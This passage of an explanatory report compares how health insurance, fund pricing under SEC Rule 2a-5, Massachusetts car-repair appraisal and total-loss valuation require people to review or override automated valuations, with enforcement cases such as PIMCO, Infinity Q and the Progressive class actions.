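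State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or employers that insure their own staff, because federal law governs both. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. Since 2026 these insurers have also had to publish the share of treatment requests they refuse and the share they approve after an appeal. These rates can reveal an insurer that refuses unusually often, but not whether its doctors read the files.

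CMS has meanwhile begun testing stronger incentives. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have screened requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare and earned a share of the savings from care they help avoid. A clinician must still make each refusal, but a company that pays the clinician has a financial reason to prefer one who rarely disagrees with its software.

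### What a fund's board may hand over

People buy and sell shares in an American mutual fund at a price based on the value of everything the fund owns. If a fund worth $100 million is valued at $102 million and investors holding a tenth of its shares cash out, they receive $200,000 that belongs to those who stay.

A fund uses the market price for any holding that has a reliable current price on an active market. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires the fund's board to determine the "fair value" of all other holdings in good faith. These include most corporate and municipal bonds, because few of them trade on a given day. Pricing services estimate bond prices with models, much as AVM suppliers do for houses.

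A board of part-time directors can't price thousands of bonds every evening. Rule 2a-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in December 2020 and funds have had to follow since September 2022, lets the board assign the work to the fund's investment adviser, the company that manages its money. A fund without an adviser can assign it to its own officers. The board can't assign it to the pricing service. Whoever does the work must:

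- assess and manage the risks in valuation, including conflicts of interest
- choose methods, apply them consistently and test whether they are accurate
- approve and monitor each pricing service
- have a process for challenging its prices.

The adviser has a conflict of interest because its fee usually depends on the value of the fund. The rule deals with this partly by separating jobs. The adviser must specify who determines fair values. The fund's portfolio managers, whose results look better when prices are high, may provide information but may not determine the values or exert substantial influence over them. The adviser reports to the board on material valuation matters every quarter and on the adequacy of the process every year. It must report a serious problem, such as a material pricing error, within five business days.

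A price challenge might begin when the pricing service values a bond at 94 and an employee of the adviser sees that the same bond sold that afternoon for 90. The employee sends the service the details. The service may lower its price, or reply that the sale was too small or too hurried to be representative. If the adviser still disagrees, it can override the price under its own written method and record the reason. The SEC had proposed that funds set criteria in advance for when to challenge a price, but the final rule leaves them to challenge prices "as appropriate".

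PIMCO, a large bond manager, shows what can happen when a fund doesn't challenge a convenient price. In 2012 its new exchange-traded fund bought small parcels of mortgage bonds, which sell at a discount because big investors don't want them. PIMCO then valued them using a pricing service's figures for large parcels. A bond bought at 80 and valued at 85 the same evening would have shown a gain of over 6% without any change in the market. The SEC found that this had inflated the fund's early results and overstated its value. PIMCO paid nearly $20 million in 2016 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The pricing service's figures were sound for large parcels, but PIMCO needed to ask whether they suited the small ones it owned, just as an appraiser has to ask whether an AVM's figure suits a house with a loft conversion.

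Overrides have caused at least as much trouble. James Velissaris, the founder of the fund manager Infinity Q, secretly altered the inputs and code in an outside pricing tool to inflate the value of complex derivatives. The fund stopped investors from withdrawing money in February 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced Velissaris to 15 years in prison. A measure that treated overrides as a sign of independence would have rated his fund highly. His case supports the rule's separation of portfolio management from pricing, but that separation works only if somebody checks who can log in to the tool.

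Even before Rule 2a-5 formalised their responsibility for valuation, directors could also be punished for leaving it to others. In 2013 eight former directors of Morgan Keegan funds settled SEC charges that they had failed to set meaningful methods for valuing mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

Funds don't have to publish how often they challenge or override prices. But a fund can compare yesterday's accepted price with today's sale, and the rule's testing requirement encourages this. A mortgage lender may wait ten years for a house to sell again. Fund boards could therefore learn fairly quickly whether overrides improve prices and whether accepted prices were too high, if they ask for figures on both.

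### Licensed appraisers and repair estimates

In Massachusetts only a licensed person may appraise damage to a motor vehicle for an insurance claim. The state's licensing board has two members from insurers, two from repair shops and one from neither. The board's regulation has long required insurers to assign a licensed appraiser to each claim, though they may choose not to when the loss is less than $1,500 after the deductible.

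Motor claims software lists the price of each part and the standard hours for each repair, and it does much of the arithmetic. Newer products can draft an estimate from photographs, but a photograph of a dented bumper doesn't show a bent bracket behind it. The appraiser has to identify the damage from the accident, separate it from older damage and decide whether to repair or replace each part.

Overriding an automated appraisal of a motor claim in Massachusetts normally involves a second professional. The insurer's appraiser and the repair shop's appraiser must try to agree on the cost, and neither may change the figures in a published manual or automated appraisal system without first negotiating with the other. For example, if the software allows four hours of labor at $50 an hour to repair a panel, and the shop's appraiser thinks corrosion will make it six and a half, they would negotiate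 over the extra $125.

In motor claims, the repair shop loses money on an estimate that is too low and the insurer on one that is too high, so someone has a reason to object to either error. Property valuation has no close equivalent, because almost everyone in a house purchase wants the valuation to reach the agreed price. The Massachusetts arrangement still has a weakness, since a shop that depends on an insurer for customers may not argue over $125.

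Repairs also produce a record of some errors. When a shop takes off the bumper and finds the bent bracket, it asks for an additional payment, known as a supplement. An insurer could count supplements to see how often its first estimates were too low, and compare the estimates appraisers accepted unchanged with those they altered. Supplements are much less useful for finding estimates that were too high, because a shop has little reason to report that a job was easier than expected.

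### Cars that cost too much to repair

If a car would cost more to repair than it is worth, the insurer pays its value before the accident. Estimating that value is much closer to valuing a house. A program finds similar cars for sale, adjusts their prices for mileage, equipment and condition, and averages the results.

Rules on these payments mostly prescribe the method. Massachusetts tells insurers to consider the car's retail book value, the price its owner paid less depreciation, any earlier damage and the cost of buying a similar car. Many other states follow a model regulation that requires insurers to itemise any deduction, state its dollar amount and be able to justify it. An insurer's employee can change a condition rating or reject an unsuitable comparable car, but most states do not require a licensed valuer to form an opinion of the figure.

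Programs usually start from advertised prices. Some then deduct a percentage because buyers tend to negotiate, and owners have brought class actions over this deduction. Owners insured by Progressive alleged that the supplier had calculated the percentage after excluding cars that sold for their advertised price. Suppose ten cars are advertised at $20,000, six sell at that price and four sell for $19,000. The average discount is $400. If the supplier excludes the six that sold at full price, the average becomes $1,000, and every owner paid on that basis receives $600 less.

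An employee handling one claim would almost certainly miss this kind of error, because the adjustment looks like a detail of the method and is the same in every file. The owner can usually demand an independent appraisal under the policy, but an appraiser who charges $400 would use up most of the $600. It therefore makes sense for each owner to accept the figure, even if the adjustment is wrong for all of them.

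A class action would solve that problem, but the courts have often refused to allow one. In the summer of 2025, federal appeals courts in Philadelphia, Chicago and Richmond each overturned an order allowing a class action against Progressive. They reasoned that Progressive had promised to pay what each car was worth, not to use a particular formula. A faulty deduction might still have produced a fair total for some owners, for example because another part of the calculation was set too high, and a court would have to look at each car to find out. Progressive agreed to pay $48 million to settle a similar case in New York, where a judge had allowed a class action.

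As under the English rule on valuation margins, the claimant must show that the final figure was wrong. This requirement is reasonable for working out damages, but it leaves a bad method in place if the method's errors are too small for anyone to sue over. A regulator doesn't have to prove what each car was worth and can order the supplier to include the six cars that sold at full price.

### Who decides, how, and what the records show

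The table sets the three fields beside property valuation.

| Field | Who must decide | What software may do | How a person overrides it | Evidence of default acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property valuation (RICS) | A named surveyor | Estimate the value | Change an input, replace the figure or reject it | A written reliability decision, but only for sampled files in high-volume work |
| Health insurance (California) | A licensed clinician, for refusals only | Approve care, or recommend a refusal | Approve the treatment | Appeals and inspections, but no count of disagreements |
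| Fund pricing (Rule 2a-5) | The board, or the adviser under its oversight | Supply prices | Challenge the price, then replace it | Tests of accuracy and reports to the board, neither of them public |
| Car repairs (Massachusetts) | A licensed appraiser | Price parts and labour | Negotiate with the other side's appraiser | Supplements, which mostly reveal low estimates |
| Written-off cars | The insurer | Estimate the value | Change a condition rating or a comparable car, or use the policy's appraisal clause | Itemised deductions in each owner's report |

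Rules that specify who must make a decision work best when that person can learn something that isn't in the software's data. An appraiser can do this by looking behind the bumper, and a doctor by opening the patient's file. Cigna's doctors had the licence the law required, but the way they worked kept them from using what they knew. SB 1120 is meant to prevent this by specifying what the doctor must consider as well as who the doctor must be.

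Rules that prescribe the process are better at catching errors that recur in every file. Testing the method against actual sale prices would have exposed the negotiation discount, which nobody could have found by inspecting one more car. Rule 2a-5 requires such tests of a fund's pricing methods, and the American rule on mortgage AVMs requires random testing. Property standards that rely on a valuer's judgement of each output require neither, so a sole practitioner could follow them carefully and still accept the same regional bias in every valuation.

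None of these rules requires a company to publish how often its reviewers accept the software's proposals. Cigna already had similar figures: it sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and its records were detailed enough to calculate the average time per case. The public learned of them only because reporters obtained the documents. The equivalent records on nH Predict, if they exist, will emerge through a lawsuit that began three years ago.

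A valuation firm's software could easily log when each valuer opens and approves an output, and a regulator could ask for each valuer's review times. The regulator would need to interpret them with some care, because 90 seconds may be enough for a standard terraced house that the valuer knows well. An average of 1.2 seconds would be hard to explain for any house. Such a log would matter more in property than in health insurance, because a patient whose claim is refused is told and has a reason to complain, whereas a buyer whose home is overvalued gets the loan and may not discover the mistake for years.
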